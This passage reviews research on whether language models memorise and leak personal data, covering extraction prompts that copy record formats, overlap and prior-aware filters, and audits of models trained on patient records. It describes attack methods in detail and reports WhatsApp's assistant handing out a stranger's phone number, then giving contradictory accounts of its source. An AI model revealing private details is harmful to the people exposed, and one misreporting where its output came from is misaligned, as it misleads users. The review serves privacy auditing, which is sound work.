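Surprisingly, knowing the format of the records helped about as much as having the redacted record. Fine-tuning raised the success rate for cities by 14.72 percentage points when the attacker knew the format, 14.60 points when the attacker had the redacted record, and 4.66 points when the attacker had only the name. (The paper's text gives 15.59 for the redacted record, but the rates in its table differ by 14.60.)

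The format prompt gives the patient's name but otherwise describes only a generic headache. It did slightly better than a prompt with the patient's real symptoms, so the real symptoms may have contributed little. The summaries and keywords may have helped mainly by making the prompt look more like the medical conversations used to fine-tune the model. Testing the right name with another patient's symptoms would be a more direct check, because the format prompt also copies the layout of the replies.

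Two details make the effect look smaller. About a third of the difference between the gains of 14.72 and 4.66 points arises because the base model did worse with the format prompt than with the name alone. The advantage also depends on giving the attacker many guesses. Within five guesses, the attacker found 2.77 per cent of cities with the format, 2.48 per cent with only the name, and 3.33 per cent with the redacted record.

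The legal data provides some further support. The format prompt found 20.25 per cent of email addresses within 50 guesses, compared with 14.88 per cent for the name alone and 13.55 per cent for the redacted record. Furukawa and Oprea calculated these rates for each person and then averaged them. The figure for the redacted record is uncertain because another table in their paper, apparently calculated without averaging by person, gives 20.08 per cent.

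Huang and colleagues had seen a similar effect in 2022. Their most successful name-only prompt imitated the header that email programs put above a quoted message, starting with the words "Original Message". The model gave 40 correct email addresses with that first line and none without it. The same prompt found 1.24 per cent of the addresses in the training data but only 0.19 per cent of those outside it, so the model had probably memorised most of the 40.

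The researchers chose this prompt after noticing the header in the training data. They admit in a footnote that, strictly speaking, this breaks their rule that the attacker has no access to that data. But an outsider could easily have thought of the same prompt, because many email programs use this header. The blank email header that Makhlouf and colleagues used also required no access to the records.

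A tester can give the attacker knowledge of the records' format without noticing. Someone who has read a clinic's records may copy the label "Patient email:" from them, put a name in front of it, and call this a name-only test. In Furukawa and Oprea's medical data, the success rate for cities was about 16 per cent with the plain sentence and 22 per cent with the format prompt. A tester who avoids the format may underestimate an attacker who knows it.

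*EL-MIA* (2025), which studies whether outsiders can tell which personal details were in a model's training data, states this assumption openly by listing "format knowledge" among the attacker's capabilities. It suggests that templates could come from partly anonymised medical records, legal files or chat logs. For a chatbot, the attacker might not need a template. Fine-tuning teaches the model to answer in the style of its training data, so anyone who asks it to draft an email to a doctor may see roughly what the records look like.

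Organisations that train a model together know the format of its training data particularly well. In *Simple Yet Effective*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) simulated five institutions, such as courts, that fine-tuned a shared model without showing each other their records. One institution attacked the model by prompting it with the 50 tokens before each name, address or other identifier in its own training data. The attacks recovered up to 56.6 per cent of the identifiers that only the victim institution held. However, the attack is untargeted, and the measure doesn't subtract common names or birthdays that the model might have produced by chance.

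### A commercial model

To test whether the attack works without access to a model's weights, Furukawa and Oprea fine-tuned Gemini-2.5-Flash on the medical conversations, using only Google's programming interface. The attacker knew only the patient's name. The share of cities guessed correctly within 50 tries rose from 2.91 per cent before fine-tuning to 8.09 per cent after it, and the share of email addresses rose from 5.45 to 13.18 per cent. These gains are close to those for Qwen2.5 7B. When the attacker could try only five email addresses per patient, however, the success rate rose less, from 3.18 to 4.55 per cent.

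The interface returned probabilities for the 20 most likely tokens at each step. This was enough for COVA's search, but not for its comparison with a generic prompt, because the attacker could not ask for the probability of a chosen answer. Somebody using an ordinary chat window would have to rely on sampling. When the researchers sampled from Qwen using only the name, they found 4.03 per cent of email addresses within 50 guesses, compared with 15.85 per cent for COVA.

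It is also uncertain how well the results apply to real people. The researchers generated most of the email addresses by adding digits or letters to a name, and a clinic's actual patients may have addresses that are easier or harder to guess. Real patients may also appear in more than two or three conversations, although repetition had no consistent effect in this experiment.

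## Whether a correct answer was remembered or guessed

Suppose Doreen Pask works for a company called Tollgate and has the email address doreen.pask@tollgate.example. A tester prompts a model with "Doreen Pask works at Tollgate. Her email address is", and the model completes the sentence correctly. The prompt contained every part of the address except the ending, so a model that had never seen the address could have guessed it. The correct answer is therefore very weak evidence of memorisation.

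In *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, published in January 2026, Luo, Chen and colleagues propose a filter for such cases. They measure how much of the target the prompt gives away:

overlap = length of the longest common substring of prompt and target / length of the target

A common substring is an unbroken run of characters that appears in both strings. The program ignores capitalization, spaces and punctuation when comparing them. For an email address, it ignores the ending (such as ".com") and scores the parts before and after the @ sign separately. It then averages the two scores, weighted by length. For a phone number, it compares only the digits.

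The prompt "The email address of Doreen Pask is" contains all ten letters of "doreenpask" but never two letters in a row from "tollgate". The overlap for her work address is therefore (10 + 1) / 18, or 0.61. Other prompts and addresses give different values:

| What the prompt contains | Address | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Name and employer | doreen.pask@tollgate.example | 1.00 |
| Name alone | Her full name at Gmail | 0.93 |
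| Name alone | doreen.pask@tollgate.example | 0.61 |
| Name alone | heron1962@example.org | 0.19 |

The Gmail address gets a high score partly because the word "email" in the prompt contains four of the five letters of "gmail". The researchers then calculate the hit rate using only records whose overlap is below a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, only the last row would count.

### Results in 32 languages

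Luo and colleagues tested three multilingual models, all trained on mC4, a public collection of web text. They found about 49,000 passages in 32 languages that linked a person's name to an email address and a phone number. They prompted each model with the 100 tokens before the detail and used greedy decoding:

| Model | Detail | Correct answers | Hit rate | Average overlap, correct | Average overlap, wrong |
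|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mGPT3, 13 billion parameters | Email | 527 | 1.08% | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| mGPT3, 13 billion parameters | Phone | 118 | 0.23% | 0.85 | 0.18 |
| mGPT3, 1.3 billion parameters | Email | 364 | 0.75% | 0.89 | 0.50 |
| mGPT3, 1.3 billion parameters | Phone | 91 | 0.19% | 0.84 | 0.18 |
| mGPT2, 560 million parameters | Email | 111 | 0.23% | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| mGPT2, 560 million parameters | Phone | 17 | 0.03% | 0.89 | 0.18 |

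For email addresses with an overlap below 0.5, the hit rate was close to zero. Many of the correct phone numbers followed a prompt that already contained a nearly identical number, such as a fax number that differed in one or two digits. The paper's appendix lists a few phone hits at lower overlap, although its main text describes phone hits as occurring only at high overlap. The largest model produced one English phone number with an overlap of 0.20 and one Swedish number with an overlap of 0.33. It also produced a Belarusian email address with no overlap. These rare cases are harder to explain as guesses.

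When prompted with a person's name, sometimes along with their phone number, the largest model produced 172 correct email addresses, a hit rate of 0.06 per cent. Of these, 143 were Gmail addresses, most of which closely resembled the owner's name. Prompting with the exact preceding text, which usually recovers memorised details more easily, produced only three of the 172.

The strongest evidence comes from 16,826 further records whose email addresses were not in the training data. At every overlap threshold, the hit rate for these records was almost the same as for the training records, so having seen an address in training made little difference to whether these models could produce it.

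The researchers also made generic requests, such as "Please list some personal email addresses", and generated about 328 million tokens. The largest model produced 140 real email addresses and 2,074 real phone numbers, about 0.3 per cent of each kind of candidate. Luo and colleagues consider this leakage negligible, partly because the output included many general addresses beginning with "info@" or "service@". But the prompts contained no clue to the phone numbers apart from a country code. Some probably matched by chance, since the model produced roughly 740,000 candidates, but the researchers do not estimate how many.

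Finally, the researchers tried eight membership inference methods. Given one passage from the training data and one from outside it, the methods typically identified the training passage 50 to 60 per cent of the time, while guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. This result is an average across passages, so it does not rule out that the model memorised a few of them.

### Were earlier reports mostly guesses?

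Luo and colleagues conclude that previously reported leaks are "better explained by cue-driven behavior than by genuine memorization". Their evidence is good for the models they tested but weaker for the earlier studies. They repeated their test on GPT-J-6B and the Enron emails, a combination that several earlier studies had used. The average overlap was 0.77 for the model's 333 correct addresses and 0.55 for its wrong answers, a much smaller difference than in the multilingual models. They do not report a hit rate at low overlap or a comparison with unseen addresses for GPT-J-6B.

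The 2022 study by Huang and colleagues contains evidence for both remembering and guessing. Of the 285 non-Enron addresses that their largest model recovered from 200 tokens of context, 243 followed a standard pattern, such as a first and last name joined by a dot. This fits the view that many of the correct answers were guesses.

But a model can also memorise an address that follows a pattern. With the prompt that imitated an email header, the same model gave 40 correct addresses, 36 of which followed a pattern. Most of the 40 were probably memorised, so an overlap filter could have excluded many memorised addresses. The evidence for memorisation is the model's lower success rate on unseen addresses. That comparison is imperfect because Huang and colleagues kept only training addresses whose domain appeared at least three times, and they do not say whether the unseen addresses met the same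 condition.

The overlap filter tests whether the prompt gives the answer away, not whether the model has memorised it. It removes most people whose addresses resemble their names, whatever the model has stored about them. It also lets through correct guesses that overlap little with the prompt. A model that answers "New York" for every patient will be right about some of them, with an overlap near zero. Subtracting the base model's success rate removes such guesses.

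There are other reasons not to apply the near-zero rate to all models:

- **Size and age.** The largest model has 13 billion parameters, and none of the three is recent. In the study by Huang and colleagues, addresses that fitted no standard pattern made up 1 of 36 correct answers from the smallest model but 42 of 285 from the largest. Larger models may therefore recover more addresses that nobody could guess from a name.
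- **Repetition.** Luo and colleagues did not select addresses by how often they appeared in the training data. Makhlouf and colleagues recovered a far larger share of the Enron addresses that occurred often.
- **Fine-tuning.** Luo and colleagues studied only what models learn in their initial training. In the earlier infilling test on fine-tuned diffusion models, the best attack recovered almost no held-out addresses, so guessing explains very little of its success.

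A low hit rate also does not imply deletion, as *Sleeping Secrets* (2026) cautions in its study of how fine-tuning can revive private information.

### Answers that are likely after any prompt

A model may also produce a correct answer because the answer is common. After "The murder was committed by", for example, it may write "John Doe" whether or not it has memorised a document containing that sentence. Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization in Large Language Models*, therefore count a suffix s as memorised only if it meets two conditions:

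P(s | p) > m and P(s | p) / P(s) > n

The first condition requires the suffix to be reasonably likely after its true prefix p, and the second requires it to be much more likely after p than elsewhere. To estimate P(s), the researchers average the suffix's probability after each of 5,000 random passages from the training data.

In the largest OPT and Llama models, 55 to 90 per cent of the sequences that met the first condition failed the second. The failure rate was highest for short names of people, places and organisations. About 40 per cent failed even in the LM-Extraction benchmark, where each sequence appears only once in the training data. These percentages depend on n, which the researchers set using texts they knew were easy to predict.

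They checked their measure against counterfactual memorisation, which compares models trained with and without a particular text:

memorisation of x = average score on x with x in the training data − average score on x without it

This comparison shows directly what the text contributed, but it takes a lot of computation. Testing 50 phrases from Wikipedia on a small GPT-2 model required 50 extra models for each repetition of the experiment. The two measures had a correlation of 0.71, so the one that takes less computation is reasonable for ranking texts but cannot fully replace retraining.

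This test and the overlap filter catch different kinds of guess. The address doreen.pask@tollgate.example would probably pass the second condition, because it is far more likely after a prompt that names Pask than after a random passage. The overlap filter would reject it at a threshold of 0.5. "New York" would pass the overlap filter but probably fail the test of Tiwari and colleagues.

### Completing a text that was not in the training data

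In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) used retraining on a much larger scale. They trained a 1.6-billion-parameter model and found 151,598 sequences of 50 tokens whose second half it reproduced exactly when given the first. They then deleted every exact copy of these sequences from the training data and trained a new model from scratch. Models retrained this way still completed up to about 40 per cent of the deleted sequences.

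The researchers searched the training data for a random selection of the sequences in this 40 per cent and found a near-copy of every one, so these were not necessarily guesses. When they deleted any passage that shared even five consecutive tokens with a target, the new model completed only about 1 per cent. Many of the sequences it still completed were simple patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals. The researchers found no case of a model composing a distinctive text by itself.

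In a second experiment, they fine-tuned models on up to 2,000 damaged copies of a recent text, such as a news article or a social media post. In one version, they replaced about half of the tokens with random ones. Even a model with 0.5 billion parameters learned to reproduce the original text exactly, although it had never been trained on an intact copy.

Liu and colleagues distinguish completion, in which a model produces the expected suffix, from extraction, which also requires proof that the text was in the training data. For privacy, the exact wording of the training data may matter less than the information it contains. If a clinic deletes Pask's message but keeps a reply that quotes it, the model can still learn her address from the reply. A tester who searched only for the deleted message could then mistake a correct answer for a guess.

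### Harm without memorisation

A person whose details a model reveals may not care whether the model remembered or guessed them. In June 2025, The Guardian reported that WhatsApp's AI assistant had given a stranger's phone number to a man who was trying to contact a train company. The number belonged to a property executive and was on his company's website. When the man asked where the number had come from, the assistant first replied that it had generated it "based on patterns", then that it was fictional, and later that it might have come from a database. These replies are also generated text, so they are poor evidence of the number's origin. The OECD's *Meta AI Chatbot on WhatsApp Leaks Private Phone Number in Privacy Breach* (2025) classifies the case as a privacy breach.

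*El extraño caso del hombre cuyo número de teléfono …* (Pérez Colomé, 2026) describes a man who received at least eight calls or messages between August and October from customers of cosmetic clinics and online pharmacies, after Gemini and ChatGPT mistakenly gave out his number. The calls would have been just as unwelcome if the chatbots had made the number up.

Some researchers argue that privacy tests concentrate too much on memorisation. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) shows that language models can infer personal attributes from text a user gives them, even if that text was never in the training data. For *Position: Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!* (2025), Mireshghallah and Li reviewed 1,322 papers on AI and privacy and found that 92 per cent dealt with memorisation or with protecting chats from direct exposure. They argue that inference, leaks by AI agents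 and the collection of scattered public facts deserve more attention. In one of their examples, ChatGPT's research tool found the name of someone's cat, a detail often used to recover passwords, in a comment hidden in a web page's code.

Others object to calling a correct inference a privacy violation. Bun, Desfontaines, Dwork and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation*, give the example of Mr S, a 40-year-old smoker. Medical studies have established that smoking causes cancer, so anyone who knows he smokes can infer that his risk is higher. The studies did not violate his privacy, and the inference would be the same if he had never taken part in one. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) similarly objects to measuring privacy loss by comparing what an attacker knows before and after a data release, because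 this counts general scientific knowledge as a breach. Han and Wang, in *Sensitive Disclosures under Differential Privacy Guarantees*, argue, however, that accurate inferences from other people's records can still disclose private information about an individual.

The objection is convincing about what a training record contributed. Suppose someone tells a clinic's model that Pask has a numb hand that is worse at night, and the model correctly suggests carpal tunnel syndrome. If a model trained only on medical textbooks would have given the same answer, the answer did not depend on Pask's record, and deleting the record would not help. But the answer could still harm her if it reached an employer. Whether the model made that harm more likely depends on what the employer could have worked out without it. With email addresses, the model may add very little. Even when Huang and colleagues supplied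 five example addresses as well as the domain, their largest model scored 37.06 per cent, against 46.85 per cent for the simple naming rule.

The remedy also depends on whether the model remembered the answer or guessed it. Removing personal details from the training data can prevent a model from memorising them, but as Tiwari and colleagues point out, it will largely fail against answers that are common anyway. To prevent a harmful guess, a developer has to restrict what the model may answer. A tester can help the developer choose by reporting how often the attack was right and how often it was right about comparable people whose records the model had never seen. The first figure indicates how many people the answers could expose, and subtracting the second from it gives an estimate of how much the training records contributed.

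## Tests on models trained on patient records

Doctors can often infer an illness from the rest of a patient's record, and a model trained on many records can learn to do the same. If the model names a patient's illness correctly, it may have memorised that patient's record or inferred the illness from other information. Testers face this problem with models trained on either doctors' written notes or coded records, which contain no sentences.

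### Models that forecast a patient's future

A coded record lists a patient's diagnoses, drugs, procedures and laboratory results in chronological order. Each event has a standard code, which the model reads as one or more tokens, and further tokens give the time between events. The model learns to predict the next token, as a chatbot does. Given the first part of a record, it can generate a plausible continuation. Researchers use these continuations to estimate, for example, how likely a patient is to return to hospital within 30 days.

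An attacker who knows part of a patient's history could give it to the model and see whether the model adds a sensitive diagnosis. Hospitals usually remove names from patient records before sharing them, so the attacker has to describe the patient by age and medical events instead of by name.

Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues (2025), in *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models*, illustrate the difference between a prediction and a leak. A model should suggest tuberculosis for a 36-year-old with weight loss and a cough, but not for a 36-year-old with high blood pressure and knee pain merely because that patient's training record mentions it.

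The researchers tested EHRMamba2, which was trained on MIMIC-IV, a collection of de-identified hospital records that other researchers can obtain. They prompted the model with nothing, with the patient's age (the only demographic detail it uses), or with the first 10, 20 or 50 codes of the patient's record. They sampled hundreds of continuations for each prompt.

The first test measured how close the model's continuations came to the real records of 3,000 training patients. The measure treats two antibiotics as more alike than an antibiotic and a painkiller, and it penalises events that come at the wrong time. Continuations were closer when the prompt contained more codes. But the best matches were short records of routine laboratory tests, mostly with normal results, so a close match did not indicate a harmful leak.

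### Sensitive diagnoses

The next test looked only for diagnoses that carry a stigma, such as HIV, alcohol abuse and schizophrenia. Tonekaboni and colleagues removed codes directly related to the condition from the prompt. They flagged a patient if more than 30 per cent of the continuations contained a diagnosis from the category under test. The table shows how many of the flagged patients really had one:

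| What the prompt contained | Infectious disease | Substance abuse | Mental health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First 10 codes | 6 of 17 | 49 of 105 | 8 of 9 |
| First 20 codes | 8 of 18 | 41 of 69 | 11 of 15 |
| First 50 codes | 23 of 56 | 162 of 281 | 202 of 280 |

(The paper labels the smaller numbers "positive prediction count", but its precision figures fit only if they are the correct predictions. The totals here follow from those figures.)

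With 50 codes, the test correctly flagged 202 patients with a mental-health diagnosis. Its recall was 0.114, so it missed nearly nine in ten patients who had one. For infectious diseases, it missed more than 98 per cent.

The zeros in the first row are less reassuring than they look, because only about 6 per cent of patients had a mental-health diagnosis and a patient's age alone would rarely lead a model to predict one in 30 per cent of continuations. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) doesn't depend on this threshold. It is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with the diagnosis than to a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. For mental health it was 0.604 with age alone and 0.724 with 50 codes. Tonekaboni and colleagues describe the results with age alone as near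 random. The small advantage over guessing may only reflect that some diagnoses are more common at certain ages.

The rise from 0.604 to 0.724 could also come from better clinical prediction, since a model can infer more about anyone's health from 50 codes than from an age. A comparison with patients outside the training data would help separate the two explanations, but the researchers report none for this test. Instead, they examined some flagged cases individually. In one, the prompt included a very low count of CD8 cells, a type of immune cell, and the model predicted HIV in more than 30 per cent of continuations. The researchers regard this as reasonable medical inference. In another, the prompt described a 48-year-old with a history of falls who had a short stay in the emergency department, and 31 per cent of continuations included alcohol abuse. The researchers count this as a failed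 test because they see no relevant clue in the prompt. But heavy drinking is a common cause of falls, so this may have been a clinical prediction too.

An attacker who can supply 50 codes already knows a great deal about the patient. Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, makes this point in MIT News' *MIT scientists investigate memorization risk in the age of clinical AI*. If an attacker needs the dates and values of a dozen laboratory tests, Ghassemi sees very little risk of harm, and asks "why would I need to attack a large foundation model for more?" This argument is convincing when the attacker has stolen the whole hospital file, but less so when they legitimately hold only part of it. For example, a laboratory company may have years of a patient's blood results but no psychiatric diagnoses, and could use the model to look for them.

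### Changing the patient's age

Tonekaboni and colleagues tested whether a flagged prediction depended on one particular patient by changing only the age in the prompt. If the model had memorised the patient's record, a small change of age might stop it from predicting the diagnosis. In two cases they describe, one of hepatitis C and one of alcohol abuse, the model kept predicting the diagnosis for people of similar ages. It was less likely to predict alcohol abuse for much older people, as one would expect if it had learned a general pattern.

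An outsider could run this test, since it requires no training data beyond the original prompt. The researchers checked it on an artificial model they had built to produce a rare digit, 9, whenever a sequence started with 0 and 1. All continuations of such a sequence contained a 9, compared with only about 2.5 per cent when the researchers changed the first digit.

This check shows that the test detects memorisation tied to the altered detail. A real model's recall of a patient's record might instead depend on an unusual series of blood tests. Changing the age would then make little difference, and the tester would wrongly conclude that the model had made a general prediction.

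The researchers also tried to distinguish patients in the training data from other patients by the probabilities the model gave to their records. Even with 1,024 tokens of each record, they found no statistically significant difference. This is some evidence against widespread memorisation, though not against memorisation of a few records.

### Comparing patients inside and outside the training data

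In *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models*, Stibbe, Placidi and colleagues (2026) centred their design on the comparison with held-out patients. They trained a 49.5-million-parameter model on the coded records of 228,508 MIMIC-IV patients and kept other patients' records out of training. They tested three versions of the model, saved early in training, at the point where it best predicted held-out records, and at the end of training.

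The reconstruction test used 3,000 training patients and 3,000 held-out ones. The model was given up to 400 tokens of each record and generated the next 100 by greedy decoding. It got more tokens right when it saw more of the record, in both groups. With 320 to 400 tokens of context, the two later versions of the model were only 0.6 to 0.7 percentage points more accurate on training patients than on held-out ones, so nearly all of the model's accuracy came from ordinary prediction rather than memorization.

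The test covered only patients with at least 500 tokens in their records. The median record has 337, so the test left out most patients.

The second test looked for depression, which about 12 per cent of the patients had in their records. The researchers took 300 training patients and 300 held-out patients with the diagnosis. They prompted the model with the start of each record, which did not mention depression, and sampled 20 continuations of up to 1,000 tokens. These are the shares of continuations that included depression:

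| Version of the model | Training patients | Held-out patients | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 15.5% | 14.9% | +0.58 |
| Best | 16.4% | 16.8% | −0.47 |
| Final | 16.0% | 17.4% | −1.45 |
| Best, patients without depression | 11.0% | 12.0% | −1.02 |

None of these differences is statistically significant. For the best version, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from −2.63 to +1.62 points, so the test found no sign of extra disclosure but could have missed a small effect.

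An attacker would learn little from a single answer, as the last row shows. The best version produced a depression diagnosis in about 16 per cent of continuations for training patients who had one and 11 per cent for those who did not. A tester who counted only correct answers would have reported 982 disclosures in 6,000 attempts for the training patients, though the model did just as well on patients outside the training data.

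Stibbe and colleagues point out that their prompts contained little medical information and that depression often appears late in a record. In about a third of the patients with depression, the diagnosis first appeared after position 1,000, which many of the continuations may never have reached. The result therefore doesn't rule out that the model memorised such diagnoses and would reveal them after a longer prompt.

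### Random labels

Held-out patients are a good control, but they can differ by chance from the patients in the training data. Stibbe and colleagues therefore trained a second model on the same records with a random label, A or B, added to the end of each. Such a label is a canary, an artificial item that testers plant in the training data to measure leakage. Medical knowledge doesn't help a model guess a random label, so the model can do consistently better than chance only by remembering patients' labels.

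The researchers gave the model each patient's record up to the label and compared the probabilities of the two letters. If π is the share of their combined probability that goes to the correct letter, the patient's score is

μ = 2π − 1

A score of 0 means that the model assigns equal probability to both labels, 1 means that it assigns all the probability to the correct label, and a negative score means that it assigns more probability to the wrong one.

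The AUROC for training patients rose from 0.512 early in training to 0.549 for the best version. At 0.549, the model correctly ranked a pair of patients with different labels about 55 times in 100. The AUROC for held-out patients stayed close to 0.5. The model had therefore memorised a little about its training patients.

In the best version, 30,529 training patients had scores above 0.1 and 22,311 had scores below −0.1. If the model had memorised nothing, the two numbers should have been about equal. The difference was 3.6 per cent of all training patients. But an attacker who relied on the model's preference in these cases would have been right in only 58 per cent of them. Only one patient had a score above 0.5 and one had a score below −0.5, so there was no small group whose labels the model had strongly memorised.

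This weak result could also mean the test was poor at detecting memorisation. To check, the researchers deliberately overfitted a model by training it for a long time on just 1,000 patients. Its AUROC was 1.000 for those patients and 0.500 for held-out ones, so the test does detect strong memorisation. They report no overfitted control for the depression test, which makes its negative result harder to interpret.

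Random labels separate memory from medical prediction better than any other method in these studies, but they are not a realistic attack, because the tester supplies the patient's whole preceding record to recover one meaningless letter. A hospital would also have to train a second model to run the test. Stibbe and colleagues found that adding the labels hardly changed how well the model forecast events such as deaths and readmissions. The average AUROC was 0.815 with the labels and 0.817 without them. This suggests that the two models are similar, but doesn't prove that the original memorised the same amount.

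### Prompts chosen with the whole training set

For the depression test, Stibbe and colleagues prompted the model with the shortest opening of each patient's record that no other training patient shared. Suppose that 400 other patients had the same first blood test as Pask, 30 of them then received the same drug, and none of those 30 had the same scan next. The prompt for Pask would stop after the scan.

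To find that point, the researchers had to compare each record with the entire training set. An attacker couldn't do this, so they wouldn't know whether the facts they had about Pask also fitted 30 other people. The attacker would probably also know different facts, since an acquaintance is more likely to have heard about last month's operation than about the first blood test in her file.

This choice gives the model just enough to single out one patient and very little from which to predict depression. If the test had then found more leakage for training patients than for held-out ones, clinical prediction would have been an unlikely explanation. But the prompt may be too short to bring out what the model has memorised. An attacker doesn't need to know where the unique opening ends and would enter everything they had. So although selecting the prompt requires knowledge that no outsider has,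 the test may still underestimate what an attacker with a long medical history could extract.

Tonekaboni and colleagues also used the training set to choose prompts for their test on patients with rare conditions. They looked for diagnosis and procedure codes that occurred only once in the training data, then prompted the model with one such code and the patient's age. An attacker may know that a condition is rare in general but can't tell whether it occurs once or 20 times in a hospital's private records.

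Choosing codes that are rare in the training data directs the test at the patients who are easiest to identify. It also makes a leak easier to trace, because if a code appears only once, the model can only have learned the details associated with it from that patient's record. But the results apply to a small, selected group, so they don't give a leak rate for patients in general. An outsider with only a list of rare diseases would waste many attempts on codes that don't occur in the training data.

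Two results in this test concerned the researchers. The codes in the prompts were for dependence on sedatives and for a mild manic episode, and the model then predicted sensitive diagnoses. But the researchers acknowledge that each of these codes already reveals a sensitive condition. Anyone who could write the prompt would therefore know most of what the model disclosed.

A separate test covered patients aged 85 and over, who make up about 5 per cent of the data and may be easier to identify. No prompt, even one with 50 codes, led to a correct sensitive prediction at the 30 per cent threshold.

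### Early attempts on doctors' notes

Written notes contain names, family circumstances and doctors' remarks, so a model trained on them could leak more than a list of codes. *Does BERT Pretrained on Clinical Notes Reveal Sensitive Data?* (Lehman, Jain and colleagues, 2021) was one of the first studies of this risk. BERT is an older kind of language model that learns by filling in missing words. The researchers trained it on notes from MIMIC-III, an earlier version of the same hospital collection. The notes had no names, so the researchers inserted invented ones, then tested the model on the 27,906 patients whose names appeared.

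Researchers gave a model trained on patient records a patient's name in a sentence such as "Mr. … is a … patient with" and measured how well each possible condition completed it. The AUROC was 0.614. Ranking the conditions by how common they were, without a model or a name, gave 0.926, so the 0.614 does not by itself show a leak. The researchers took these frequencies from the training data, which gave their baseline a small advantage, but they expect that figures from another hospital would be similar.

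Putting the patient's name in every sentence of the notes barely changed this result. The researchers also trained a small classifier to read conditions from BERT's internal representations. It scored 0.917 with the patient's name and 0.932 without it, so the name did not help. When they tried to tell which names the model had seen in training, the AUROC was 0.508.

A method based on generated text gave less clear results. When every sentence in the training notes contained a name, 84 of the 100 highest-ranked names belonged to patients in the data. However, the software also mistook words such as "young" and "date" for names, which may have inflated the score. Lehman and colleagues warned that models that generate text left to right might memorise more than BERT, and advised researchers to consider releasing only models trained on fully de-identified notes.

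### The start of a patient's note

Later work on such models found far more copying. In *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, published in *Nature Communications* in June 2026, Li, Qian and colleagues (2025) prompted models with the true beginnings of training texts. They let each model generate 500 tokens and counted a case as memorised if at least 30 consecutive tokens matched the original. This rule is more lenient than the usual exact match of the next 50 tokens, so the rates are not directly comparable with those for general language models.

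Me-LLaMA 13B, a medical model whose training data included MIMIC-III notes, copied 30 tokens in 15.32 per cent of cases when given a 50-token prompt. Llama 2 7B, a smaller version of the general model that Me-LLaMA's developers started from, did so in 0.10 per cent.

Li and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 3 8B to suggest diagnoses, using 10,000 inpatient records from the Yale New Haven Health System. The next table shows how often it copied 30 tokens from these records:

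| Length of prompt | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens | 0.00% | 2.29% |
| 100 tokens | 0.08% | 3.89% |
| 200 tokens | 0.69% | 17.26% |
| 300 tokens | 4.17% | 23.82% |
| 500 tokens | 7.24% | 28.17% |

The rate before fine-tuning rises to 7 per cent even though the model had not been trained on these records, probably because long notes repeat phrases already in the prompt. Fine-tuning on hospital notes also teaches a model their standard wording, which could explain part of the remaining difference. The researchers had set aside 3,000 other Yale records, and testing the fine-tuned model on those would have shown how large that part was.

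In its outputs for the 10,000 training records, the fine-tuned model reproduced 3,192 pieces of protected health information (identifying details in medical records): 2,212 dates and ages, 901 names and 79 locations. The researchers checked each one against the patient's record but don't describe checking whether it was already in the prompt, so an age that the model merely repeated from the prompt might count as a leak. The names can include those of clinicians, and the paper gives the example of a doctor who signed a report.

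A manual review of 200 outputs that overlapped with the original records found 30 identifying details that the automatic search had missed, 23 of which were the patient's sex. It also found 98 sensitive details outside the standard definition, such as drug or alcohol use and a death in the family.

The study's widely quoted figure that up to 87 per cent of memorised content survives later fine-tuning comes from a model trained on clinical guidelines, not patient records, and tested with 500-token prompts. Much of what that model memorised was harmless. Of 400 passages copied from the guidelines, 192 contained the same website disclaimer.

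Li and colleagues consider a 50-token opening realistic when an attacker can easily obtain short pieces of the data. This condition fits published guidelines better than it fits hospital notes.

### What an appointment reminder can reveal

In *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026) prompted a model with facts that somebody might know about a patient instead of the opening of a note. They used Qwen3.5-9B, which they had further trained on 378,035 notes from 26,948 patients of small family practices, with the names left in. At the lowest level of knowledge, the attacker knew the patient's age, sex, marital status, occupation and number of children, with or without the name. At a higher level, the attacker knew the name, date of birth, date of the last visit, doctor and practice location, which a relative might read in an appointment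 reminder.

Given only public facts, the model copied very little and did no better than chance at revealing sensitive diagnoses. Given the appointment details, it generated notes of which 95.9 per cent contained at least 30 consecutive tokens from the patient's own records. On average, the copied text came from 2.81 different notes. The AUROC was 0.91 for abortion and 0.82 for HIV.

The researchers designed the test to separate these disclosures from clinical guesses. For each diagnosis, they selected 200 patients from the training data and 200 from outside it, and half of each group had the diagnosis. They matched the groups by age, sex and number of notes. They removed drugs associated with the diagnosis from prompts that listed medication. They used another language model to judge whether each generated note disclosed the diagnosis, including indirectly through symptoms or drugs.

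Two features of the experiment may make the leak look larger. Every patient in the training data had at least one sensitive diagnosis, because the researchers wanted to estimate an upper limit on harm. Notes in the training data also start with the appointment details, so a prompt that contains them may work partly because it looks like the opening of a real note. Furukawa and Oprea found a similar effect when they copied the format of their records.

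When the attacker used the appointment details, 36 per cent of the copied tokens were standard phrases, such as section headings and lists of symptoms the patient did not have. But the remaining text included details of individual patients' care, which the attacker could obtain without having any of the note.

These results differ sharply from those for the coded records, but the studies differ in too many ways to identify the cause. Ronaghi and colleagues tested a model with about 180 times as many parameters as the one Stibbe and colleagues tested, and its training records included names. Doctors also often copy text from one note into the next, so the same sentence about a patient may appear many times in the training data. An attacker who has only an appointment reminder also has much more to gain than Ghassemi's attacker, who already has a dozen laboratory results.

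## Planted secrets and the limits they can prove

The random labels that Stibbe and colleagues planted in patient records had only two possible values, so anyone could guess one correctly half the time. A longer random secret gives clearer evidence because a model is very unlikely to produce it by chance. Testers who plant such secrets, called canaries, also know how many values the secret could have taken and how often it appeared in training, and nobody is harmed if the model outputs it.

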